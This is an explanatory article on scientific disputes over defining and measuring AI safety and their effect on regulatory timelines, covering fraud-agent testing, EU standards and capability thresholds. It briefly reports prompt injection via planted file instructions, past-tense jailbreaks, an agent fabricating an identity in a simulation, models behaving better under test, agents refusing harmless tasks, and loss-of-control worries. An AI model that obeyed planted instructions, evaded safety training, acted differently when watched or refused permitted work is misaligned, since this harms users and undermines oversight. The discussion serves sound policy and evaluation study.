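# Scientific disagreement over how AI safety is defined and measured, and its effect on regulatory timelines

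## How a safety test becomes a legal requirement

AI safety regulation consists of laws and official rules that require companies to keep their AI systems from doing harm and, in many cases, to show that they have done so, usually through testing. Researchers disagree about which properties make a system safe and how to test for them, while legislators set dates by which companies must comply. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, said at a conference in New York in December 2024 that officials can hardly recommend safeguards when "we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't" (Dastin, Li and Hu, 2024, *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux*).

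Kelly gave two examples. Users can often get round the guard rails that AI companies build into their models by using tricks called jailbreaks. Companies can also put digital watermarks on AI-generated images so that viewers recognise them, but people can tamper with the marks so easily that authorities have no sound advice to give industry.

Kelly had just chaired the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, whose ten members were working towards safety tests that would be compatible across countries. The network, since renamed, completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The guidance is progress on Kelly's problem, but agreeing on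 how to run a test well is easier than agreeing on what to test for or which score should keep a product off the market.

### Four decisions, with fraud as the example

Turning an idea of safety into a legal duty takes four decisions. Someone has to choose a safety property, meaning a feature the system must have or a behaviour it must avoid. Someone also has to choose how to measure it, set the level that counts as a pass, and attach a duty and a date. Different people often make these decisions, and not always in that order.

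Hardly anyone would object to the property "does not help with fraud", and a test of roughly this property exists. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the same international network gave tasks to two AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools as well as write text. The testers wanted to learn about methods rather than certify anything, which may be why they are so open about where they had to use their judgement.

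The test's definition of fraud included financial fraud, identity theft, unauthorised access and plagiarism, though a banking regulator would probably have left plagiarism out. The tasks also covered two different situations. In one, a criminal user asks the agent to find a fake passport. In the other, an innocent user asks the agent to read a file, which contains a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent could refuse every criminal request and still obey the planted instruction. The phrase "does not help with fraud" therefore covers at least two properties, refusing criminals and resisting manipulation, and a law that used the phrase would have to specify whether it required both.

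Choosing a measure was harder. The testers wrote simulated tools, so that nothing the agents did had real effects, and prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, about half of them on fraud. When the request was openly malicious, only an outright refusal counted as a pass, so an agent that did part of the job failed. When the request was innocent and the malicious instruction was planted, the agent passed if the planted instruction did not work, but failed if it refused the innocent task. That rule is sensible, since an agent that refuses everything is useless, but it means that the failure rate overstates how often the agents assisted fraud. The overall pass rate on fraud was about 35%, and some of the other 65% of cases were refusals of harmless work.

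Results also depend on the scorer, the part of a test that turns a model's answer into a score. Seah and colleagues compared human annotators with two language models acting as judges. Across the fraud and data-leakage tasks, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. When one task told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, the humans called the task malicious but the model judges called it benign. The humans failed agents that started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a clarifying question, while some of the model judges passed them. The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another.

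A few agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. It is unclear whether that agent would have done the same for a real fraudster. Researchers might avoid this problem by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI system than without it. That would require human participants and a much longer study, and it might rank the same two agents differently.

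Seah and colleagues set no pass level for an agent as a whole. If a legislature set one at 90%, an agent whose true pass rate was exactly 90% would usually score between 83% and 97% on the roughly 78 fraud tasks in each language, and would fail on about half of its attempts. This estimate treats the tasks as independent draws. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once. More tasks and more runs would reduce the error, but would take more money and time.

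An agent that refuses 90% of malicious requests may not be safe enough, because a fraudster can try again. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts give the fraudster a 65% chance of at least one success. One legislator might therefore insist on a refusal rate close to 100%. Another might consider only marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what existing tools already make possible, and accept a lower rate because fraudsters have other ways to write a phishing email. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, finds no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's own decision about how much risk is acceptable. It also notes that older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and that computer scientists cannot yet give such assurances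 for AI.

The last step is to define the legal duty. A process rule governs what a developer must do, document or disclose, such as "run a fraud test before release and publish the score". An outcome rule governs what a system must achieve or must not do, such as "refuse at least 90% of fraudulent requests". A developer can comply with the process rule even if its system scores very badly, but the outcome rule means little until somebody has settled the measure and the pass level. Under either rule, legislators must decide who has the duty, which could be the company that trained the model or the company that turned it into an agent and connected it to a payment system. They must also decide whether one test before release is enough or testing has to continue while people use the system.

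### What standards do in law

The European Union's AI Act shows what happens when legislators make the last decision and leave the middle two to others. The Act puts its strictest testing duties on "high-risk" systems, those that could do significant harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must test such a system before they put it on the market, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. It names no metric and no threshold. (An agent like those in the fraud exercise is not automatically high-risk, although a high-risk product may contain one.)

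Technical standards, which are documents agreed by a recognised body, are supposed to set out how to meet or test a requirement. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised standards organisations, whose experts draft the text by consensus. The Commission then checks the draft against the law and, if it is satisfactory, publishes the reference in the Official Journal.

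When a firm follows a listed standard, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. This is called the presumption of conformity, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If a listed standard prescribed a fraud test, a provider that followed it would not need to defend the choice of tasks or the 90% threshold. Article 40 of the Act (*AI Act Documents*) limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard about refusing to help criminals would not protect a firm on requirements about planted instructions.

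A law can take effect before the standard that tells firms how to comply, because the duty comes from the law and the standard only offers one accepted way of meeting it. The European Commission traces this division to the "New Approach" of 1985, under which EU legislation states essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. Legislators set the date on which the duty begins, but they have much less control over when the standard is ready, because drafting is a private, consensus-based process in which the Commission may monitor and advise but may not dictate the technical content. For the AI Act, the Commission first requested standards in 2023, before the law had passed, and issued an amended request in 2025. The standards still ran late, and the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

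A firm that reaches the deadline with no standard to follow must still meet the requirement. It has to choose its own metrics and thresholds and be ready to defend them to an authority that may have chosen different ones. The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out the Act's fallback. The Commission may issue its own "common specifications" if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no listed standard is expected within a reasonable period. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a listed standard. A firm may depart from them if it can justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

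Even a finished standard might not set a numerical threshold. The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), warned in its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. The JRC mainly wanted standards to set general requirements for choosing metrics and thresholds and for proving that the choice is appropriate. Under such a standard, the firm would choose both and follow instructions on how to justify its choice.

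### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

Kelly was talking about safeguards, but legislators face the same problem with almost any rule about AI. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

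Bengio and colleagues regard the use of AI in scams and fraud as well documented, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe it is. If a legislature acted now, it might write a refusal test into law, and companies could spend years training models to pass it while criminals switched to planted instructions. If it waited for good data on prevalence, people would keep losing money in the meantime.

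Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. They give three main reasons. First, many benchmarks, which are evaluations with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, do not accurately measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Researchers call this a failure of construct validity. Second, good benchmark results may also be a poor guide to behaviour in use. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For example, other researchers got past safety training simply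 by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

The gap makes the dilemma worse because some of the missing evidence will not appear however long a legislature waits for better laboratory tests. It can come only from watching systems in use, by which time any harm will have begun. Developers already have other evidence, such as what went wrong in training and how their models did on internal evaluations, but they often keep it to themselves. A disclosure rule could help legislatures get that evidence, whatever researchers think of the tests.

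Two separate disputes follow from this. One is about what safety is and how to test for it, and it affects the choice of property, the measure and, in part, the pass level. Even the scope of the subject changes. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy and copyright, and Bengio and colleagues left them out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They did not deny that the other harms matter, and they wanted to complement assessments that cover them. But a legislator who used the 2026 edition to define safety would write a different law from one who used the 2025 edition.

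The second dispute is over whether to regulate before researchers have settled the first. Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation on this. A person's position on one dispute doesn't determine their position on the other. A researcher who thinks the fraud test is poor may still want a law now requiring companies to run it and publish the results, because the results would show how to improve it. Another may think the test is fairly good but oppose a binding pass level, fearing that companies would train their models to pass the test and neglect everything it doesn't measure.

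## Safety as the prevention of catastrophe

Some researchers, and several leading AI companies in their own policies, treat safety mainly as the prevention of very large harms. They worry about models that help people build biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks big enough to shut down hospitals or power grids, and AI systems that escape human control. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the worry about control to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that as machines grew more capable, they might dominate people. Wang's legislative example of this view is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that aimed to prevent incidents with mass casualties or great financial damage but was vetoed by the governor. Wang notes that a model could satisfy that bill and still fail the White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights, which also covered discrimination and bias.

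### The case for putting rare harms first

The argument starts from what courts and regulators already do. If a fraudster uses AI to empty a bank account, the police can investigate and the bank may refund the money. If a company's hiring software discriminates, a rejected applicant can sue. These remedies often fail, but people who hold the catastrophe view can admit that and still argue for better enforcement of fraud and discrimination law. Such laws mostly apply after the harm, and society can learn from each case before the next one.

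A catastrophe may leave no chance to repair the harm afterward. No payment makes up for an engineered pandemic. A company also cannot pay damages beyond what it owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters it less than the size of the harm would warrant. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, they might also lose the ability to correct the mistake.

Incident data can miss a serious risk when the harmful event is rare. If AI added a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills a million people, it would cause an average of a thousand deaths a year, enough to justify strict rules in most industries. Yet a legislature that waited ten years for incident data would have a 99% chance of seeing no such event. The argument is weakest in its choice of numbers, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the real chance. At one in a million, the average falls to one death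 a year. People who define safety as the prevention of catastrophe therefore need something they can measure before the harm happens.

### How a capability threshold works

Developers who define safety as preventing catastrophe measure whether their models have dangerous abilities. A developer identifies a harm and the abilities a model would need to cause it. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must add safeguards, and tests its models against that threshold. Companies describe these steps in documents they call safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

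*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) looks most closely at Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Version 1.0 defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic sorted models into levels loosely based on biology laboratory safety levels. Level 2 covered the general-purpose models of the time, which might offer unreliable information about bioweapons. A model reached level 3 if it posed a substantial risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or showed a low-level ability to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to test for these abilities each time training computing power grew fourfold, and to decide whether it needed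 more safeguards before it scaled up further.

This approach appeals to legislators because it requires little of developers with weak models. It also lets people agree on safeguards before anyone has a finished product to defend.

In a capability test, testers try to get the best performance they can from a model, for example by giving it tools and several attempts. In a propensity test, they put the model in a situation and observe what it tends to do. The fraud exercise by Seah and colleagues mostly tested propensity, because a pass depended on whether the agent refused.

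For weapons, a model's capability matters more than its propensity, since a determined user will try to get round any refusal. For loss of control, both matter. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, considered both in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm within those companies. In its own summary, which Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces, METR sorted its findings under means (capability), motive (propensity) and opportunity.

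On this view, a model that is unable to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its motives, provided the test measured its full capabilities. Once a model is able to cause one, the developer must rely on safeguards and on evidence about the model's motives. Evidence about motives is weaker than evidence of inability, because a model that can detect a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

### A threshold in practice: AI that speeds up AI research

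Developers' most visible tests have been for biological and cyber abilities, but the most disputed threshold in late 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that a system able to design its own successor might increase the risk of humans losing control, and that securing and monitoring such systems would matter much more. Faster research harms nobody by itself, but reaching the threshold is an early sign that people may soon have less time to prepare safeguards for each new model.

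Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways Anthropic can meet this threshold under its current policy. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. To apply the second test, Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much, and with the pace it would expect now without AI's help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. An expected doubling is enough, even if Anthropic has not yet observed it.

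A pace is harder to measure than a skill. By August 2026, Anthropic's models scored so well on its best tests of research tasks that the tests no longer told strong models apart, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR similarly concluded that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

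A staff survey did not solve the problem either. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before full automation. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

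#### "Less than a factor of 2"

In its public August report, which covered events up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

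METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and complained that the public version, "less than 2", understated the acceleration. The complaint seems fair, since a reader could easily imagine 1.3, and "roughly two" would have been more informative. But the two organisations disagreed less than this suggests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, and said only that Anthropic had *plausibly* crossed its threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

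#### METR's estimate

METR published that review on 5 November 2026 together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

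The part of this that outsiders can follow rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

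The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump from one model, Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. The internal models make that explanation hard to believe, and adding the latest of them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

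METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One interviewee named hiring as probably the biggest cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how far this evidence applies to messier work.

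Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. The evidence for *some* acceleration at Anthropic looks fairly strong, since even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above one, but the evidence for a factor of two is much weaker and depends partly on trusting METR.

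#### Why researchers can be ten times faster when progress is only twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far larger figure, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic has also said that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to show that these figures need not conflict with METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

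In this model, the capability of an AI system depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Growth rates of multiplied quantities add, so if computing power grows at rate *c* and efficiency at rate *m*, capability grows at *c* + *m*. Doubling that rate while *c* stays the same requires efficiency to grow at *c* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times its old rate. That is three times as fast if the two rates began equal, and 2.5 times as fast if computing power grew half as fast as efficiency. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

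Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, efficiency gains rise with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much effective labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times, a figure Cotra calls very uncertain. The estimate is close to the poll result, but the model is so simple and the poll so informal that the agreement may be luck. Converting code into research speed is just as hard. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has published a model for doing so and says that colleagues disagree with it.

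Legislators should therefore be careful about which speed-up a rule refers to. A rule triggered by a doubling of researchers' productivity would have applied much earlier than one triggered by a doubling of the pace of progress.

#### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Cotra concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Four days later, on 10 November, the company announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the announcement, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true,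 because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

A good reason to let expectation count is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the prospectus that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. The drawback is that outsiders cannot assess the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted forecasts that METR had seen.

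#### Why another company could get a different answer

Another developer might make the same comparison on its own models and find no speed-up. Both companies' results could be accurate, since they would have different staff, tools and models, and AI might have helped one of them more. But the methods could also produce part of the gap. Any capability index depends on the choice of benchmarks and models, and METR's figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it changed the models. The baseline also matters, because Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make its later rise look steeper. A company that had been improving quickly all along would show less of a change. If a law attached duties to a doubling of the pace, it would have to specify the baseline, the index and the list of models, or two companies could reach opposite conclusions from similar progress.

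### Kasirzadeh's six challenges

In 2024, Kasirzadeh analysed version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy as if it were a measuring instrument. Catastrophic risk is a construct that nobody can observe directly, so a developer infers it from test scores and other signs and reports it as a level. Kasirzadeh asked whether the levels matched the risk and whether different assessors would assign the same level, and identified six problems.

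Anthropic's definition of catastrophe applied to one model at a time, although models that are each safe alone might do serious harm together. It also counted only harm that a model caused directly, which left out indirect effects such as an arms race between countries or a gradual loss of trust in democratic institutions. Anthropic has partly addressed both gaps. Its research threshold now covers the pace of progress across models, and any harm from faster research would be indirect. But one company's framework can hardly test how its models would interact with a competitor's. Slow political damage also seems to remain outside the framework. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the August report as dealing with autonomy, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons.

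Another objection was that Anthropic had not yet specified level 4 and above. Kasirzadeh feared that developers would postpone difficult safeguards to levels that nobody had described. The doubling test is an improvement, because outsiders can at least argue about whether Anthropic has met it. Anthropic's plans for what to do after meeting it are less definite. According to Zinner, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems, and systematically check how its models behave. Yet when it announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications".

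Kasirzadeh also asked why a catastrophe should begin at thousands of deaths and not at 10,000 or 100,000. A developer could argue for a higher figure to escape stricter rules. The objection still applies, and the factor of two, a convenient round number, is open to the same question. Nothing in the dispute between METR and Anthropic suggests that progress becomes dangerous at exactly twice the old rate.

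The fifth challenge concerned red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Testers may be less inventive than real attackers, they cannot try every input, and people will use the model in conditions that the test did not cover. These problems remain, and saturated tests have added the opposite one, since a test that every strong model passes gives little indication of how far each model's abilities exceed it.

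Finally, Kasirzadeh wanted developers to answer for false negatives, cases in which they rate a model as less dangerous than it is. METR's reviews are some progress toward this, and METR kept control of its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so. Anthropic also disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Kasirzadeh proposed tying financial obligations to the accuracy of a developer's risk ratings and, in the meantime, applying the precautionary principle at the higher levels, which would require the developer to show that its system was safe.

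### The developers' reply

Anthropic has never claimed that its measurements are precise. In version 1.0 of the policy, it called evaluations "fundamentally difficult" and acknowledged disagreement about which threats to test for. Its November decision suggests it would defend an imprecise threshold by arguing that a company can act on a rough forecast while researchers still disagree about whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1. That is a reasonable answer to the complaints about validity, at least when the developer errs on the side of caution, as Anthropic arguably did here.

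Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish defended them on the grounds that the withheld details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. This argument is hard to dismiss for anyone who thinks faster AI research is dangerous, since publishing the evidence could bring about the harm that the threshold is supposed to be a warning of. The argument is weaker against showing the full evidence to a government body that would keep it confidential.

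Developers also point to competition. Anthropic separates its own plans from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, and says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A company that paused alone might only let a less careful rival take the lead. If so, a company's framework will be least reliable when its safeguards would most weaken its competitive position, and Kasirzadeh's proposal to build such frameworks into regulation becomes more persuasive.

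## Safety as the prevention of harm wherever a system is used

Many researchers would call an AI system unsafe if it injures, defrauds or discriminates against people, however many people it harms. They would apply this to a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, even though the tool would stay below every capability threshold in Anthropic's policy because it cannot help anyone build a weapon or speed up AI research.

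The arithmetic used to argue for putting catastrophes first, in which a rare disaster averaged a thousand deaths a year, also supports this view. Suppose that ten million people a year ask a chatbot for medical advice, and that one in 10,000 dies after following a wrong answer. That is also a thousand deaths a year, and investigators could calculate it from records instead of guessing. A legislature that regulates to prevent the rare disaster has no obvious reason to ignore the chatbot's mistakes, although they are easier to correct.

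Mild harms can add up in the same way. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, reports on a January 2023 workshop of safety engineers, AI researchers and lawyers. The participants agreed that the number of people a system reaches matters as much as its direct effect on each of them. Their main example was a social media feed that makes one user unhappy about their body. The feed may reach millions of people every day, even if its effect on one user seems minor.

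Lawsuits are also a weaker remedy for these harms than they seem. Rejected applicants won't sue unless they suspect that something went wrong, and few can see how the software scored anyone else. If hundreds of companies buy the same tool, an applicant may meet the same error at all of them, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects only one company's applicants. In a 2023 speech that Wang quotes, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, objected to measuring safety by scale alone. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, Harris asked, "is that not existential for her?"

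### The Safety Conception

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad view as a definition of the research field. Their "Safety Conception" holds that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on biased lending then counts just as much as work on bioweapons. The definition excludes most research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on what a company owes to someone it has already harmed, because it has other aims.

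Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if they saw it, but they find two habits in the field that conflict with it. One is to treat safety as mainly or only about catastrophes from future systems. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, defined the field as preventing harmful consequences of every kind, and then described it as focusing particularly on existential risks. The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in engineered systems, estimating how likely they are and recommending ways to reduce them. This excludes useful work that doesn't use engineering methods, such as a philosophical argument about whether intelligent agents would seek power or a proposal to license large models, even though both aim to prevent harm.

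Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the definitions by asking how well each would explain why existing safety research belongs together and how well it would help to reduce harm. On the first question, they point out that much of the field's central work has no special connection with catastrophe. Researchers who try to make models resist hostile inputs experiment on present systems, and their methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model also produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training text contained both.

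On the second purpose, they compare three imaginary research communities. One ranks projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent, another considers only catastrophes, and a third accepts only engineering methods. The last two will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more harm, and governments that consult them will hear from fewer of the relevant experts. A definition limited to future catastrophes also lets companies talk about safety while resisting rules on the harm their products do now.

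Someone worried about engineered pandemics might fear that research on bias would crowd out research on pandemics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its *automatic* priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm. They suspect it would not, but give little argument for this.

Their comparison requires estimating how much harm each project will prevent. Nobody can do this well when one project concerns a biased loan model and the other an AI system that does not exist yet. A field that cannot rank its projects might reasonably split into specialities, as medicine does, with catastrophe as one of them. But this doesn't justify giving one speciality the name of the whole field, or letting only its specialists advise governments on safety.

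### Chemistry help in different settings

The Safety Conception is a way of classifying research projects, so a legislator could not use it to decide whether a particular system is safe. Many people who hold the broad view also claim that safety is a property of a model together with its users and setting.

Suppose a model can predict how toxic a chemical mixture will be. A company that makes cleaning products uses it to discard dangerous recipes, but a poisoner could use the same predictions to choose one. When a pupil in a school laboratory asks whether two substances are safe to mix, the main danger is a wrong answer. A model that scores higher on a chemistry test is therefore safer for the pupil but more dangerous in the hands of the poisoner, so no single score could show that it is safe in both cases.

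Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In their view, the assumption that safety is a property of the model is so common that people rarely state it. They think it explains why companies invest so much in red-teaming before release, and why policymakers look for a threshold of training compute above which a model becomes dangerous enough to regulate. If they are right, many of the best safeguards against the poisoner, such as checks by the shops that sell the ingredients, lie outside the model.

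A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts some of their points but argues that some safeguards belong in the model. In the chemistry example, a model that knows nothing about nerve agents cannot help anyone make one, whatever the setting. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run it without the developer's filters, so changes to the model may be the only safeguard the developer has left. Capability thresholds therefore make most sense for the few abilities that hardly any legitimate user needs, and much less sense for ordinary chemistry, because a model without that knowledge would be useless to the school and the manufacturer.

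*Findings & Recommendations* (2024), by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), largely agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor. NAIAC advises the US president, and its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, academics and a trade unionist. The report drew lessons from Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, where organisations failed as well as machines. It cited a finding by Weidinger and colleagues that 86% of evaluations of generative AI examined what a system could do, rather than how people interacted with it or how it affected society. NAIAC wanted more tests with human participants, more pilot schemes, and studies of a system's effects before and after release.

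That advice makes it harder for legislators to set a timetable. A developer can test a model for knowledge of nerve agents before release, but it cannot test the model in every setting where it will be used, because most of those settings do not exist yet. Some testing has to wait until a school or a factory adopts the model.

### Setting a target for the whole system

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) reports that the dominant definition in safety engineering is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Hardly any system has zero risk, so somebody has to make a value judgement about how much is acceptable, which depends on the industry and the use.

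Suppose a group of schools uses a chemistry assistant that answers 100,000 questions a year about mixing substances, and that one answer in 1,000 wrongly calls a dangerous mixture safe. Teachers check the answers and catch 95% of these mistakes. One in 50 of the mistakes they miss injures a pupil. The expected number of injuries is

100,000 × 1/1,000 × 5/100 × 1/50 = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years. If the schools have set a target of one every twenty years, the system fails. They could meet the target with a model that makes half as many mistakes, or with teachers who catch 97.5% of them. For harms more severe than a minor burn, they would presumably set a stricter target.

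A model that does better when tested alone can still make the whole system more dangerous. NAIAC warned that people may miss errors because they trust algorithms too much. If the schools bought the model with half as many mistakes and the teachers then stopped checking, 50 mistakes a year would reach pupils and cause one injury a year, ten times the previous rate.

The method works less well for attacks than for accidents. Unlike a pupil, a poisoner tries to defeat the safeguards, so past frequencies are a poor guide to what the poisoner will achieve. Engineers also need to compare the severity of harms, which is easier for injuries than for lost job offers. Even when discrimination is the only harm considered, common measures of fairness can conflict.

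The goal of preventing harm also needs a baseline. Einarsson and colleagues note that "safe" could mean that a system causes no harm, that it does more good than harm, or that it causes less harm than whatever it replaces. A self-driving car that crashes half as often as human drivers is safe by the third definition but not by the first.

### Has the word stretched too far?

Safety engineers traditionally cared about harm to health, property and the environment, and discrimination was at most a secondary concern. Fearnley and Habli argue that in AI the word "safety" has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of Haslam's examples is bullying, which once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children and now also covers adults who shun a colleague. Fearnley and Habli count systemic injustice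 and existential risk as horizontal creep, in which a concept takes in new kinds of harm, and damage to everyday emotional wellbeing as vertical creep, in which it takes in milder harms.

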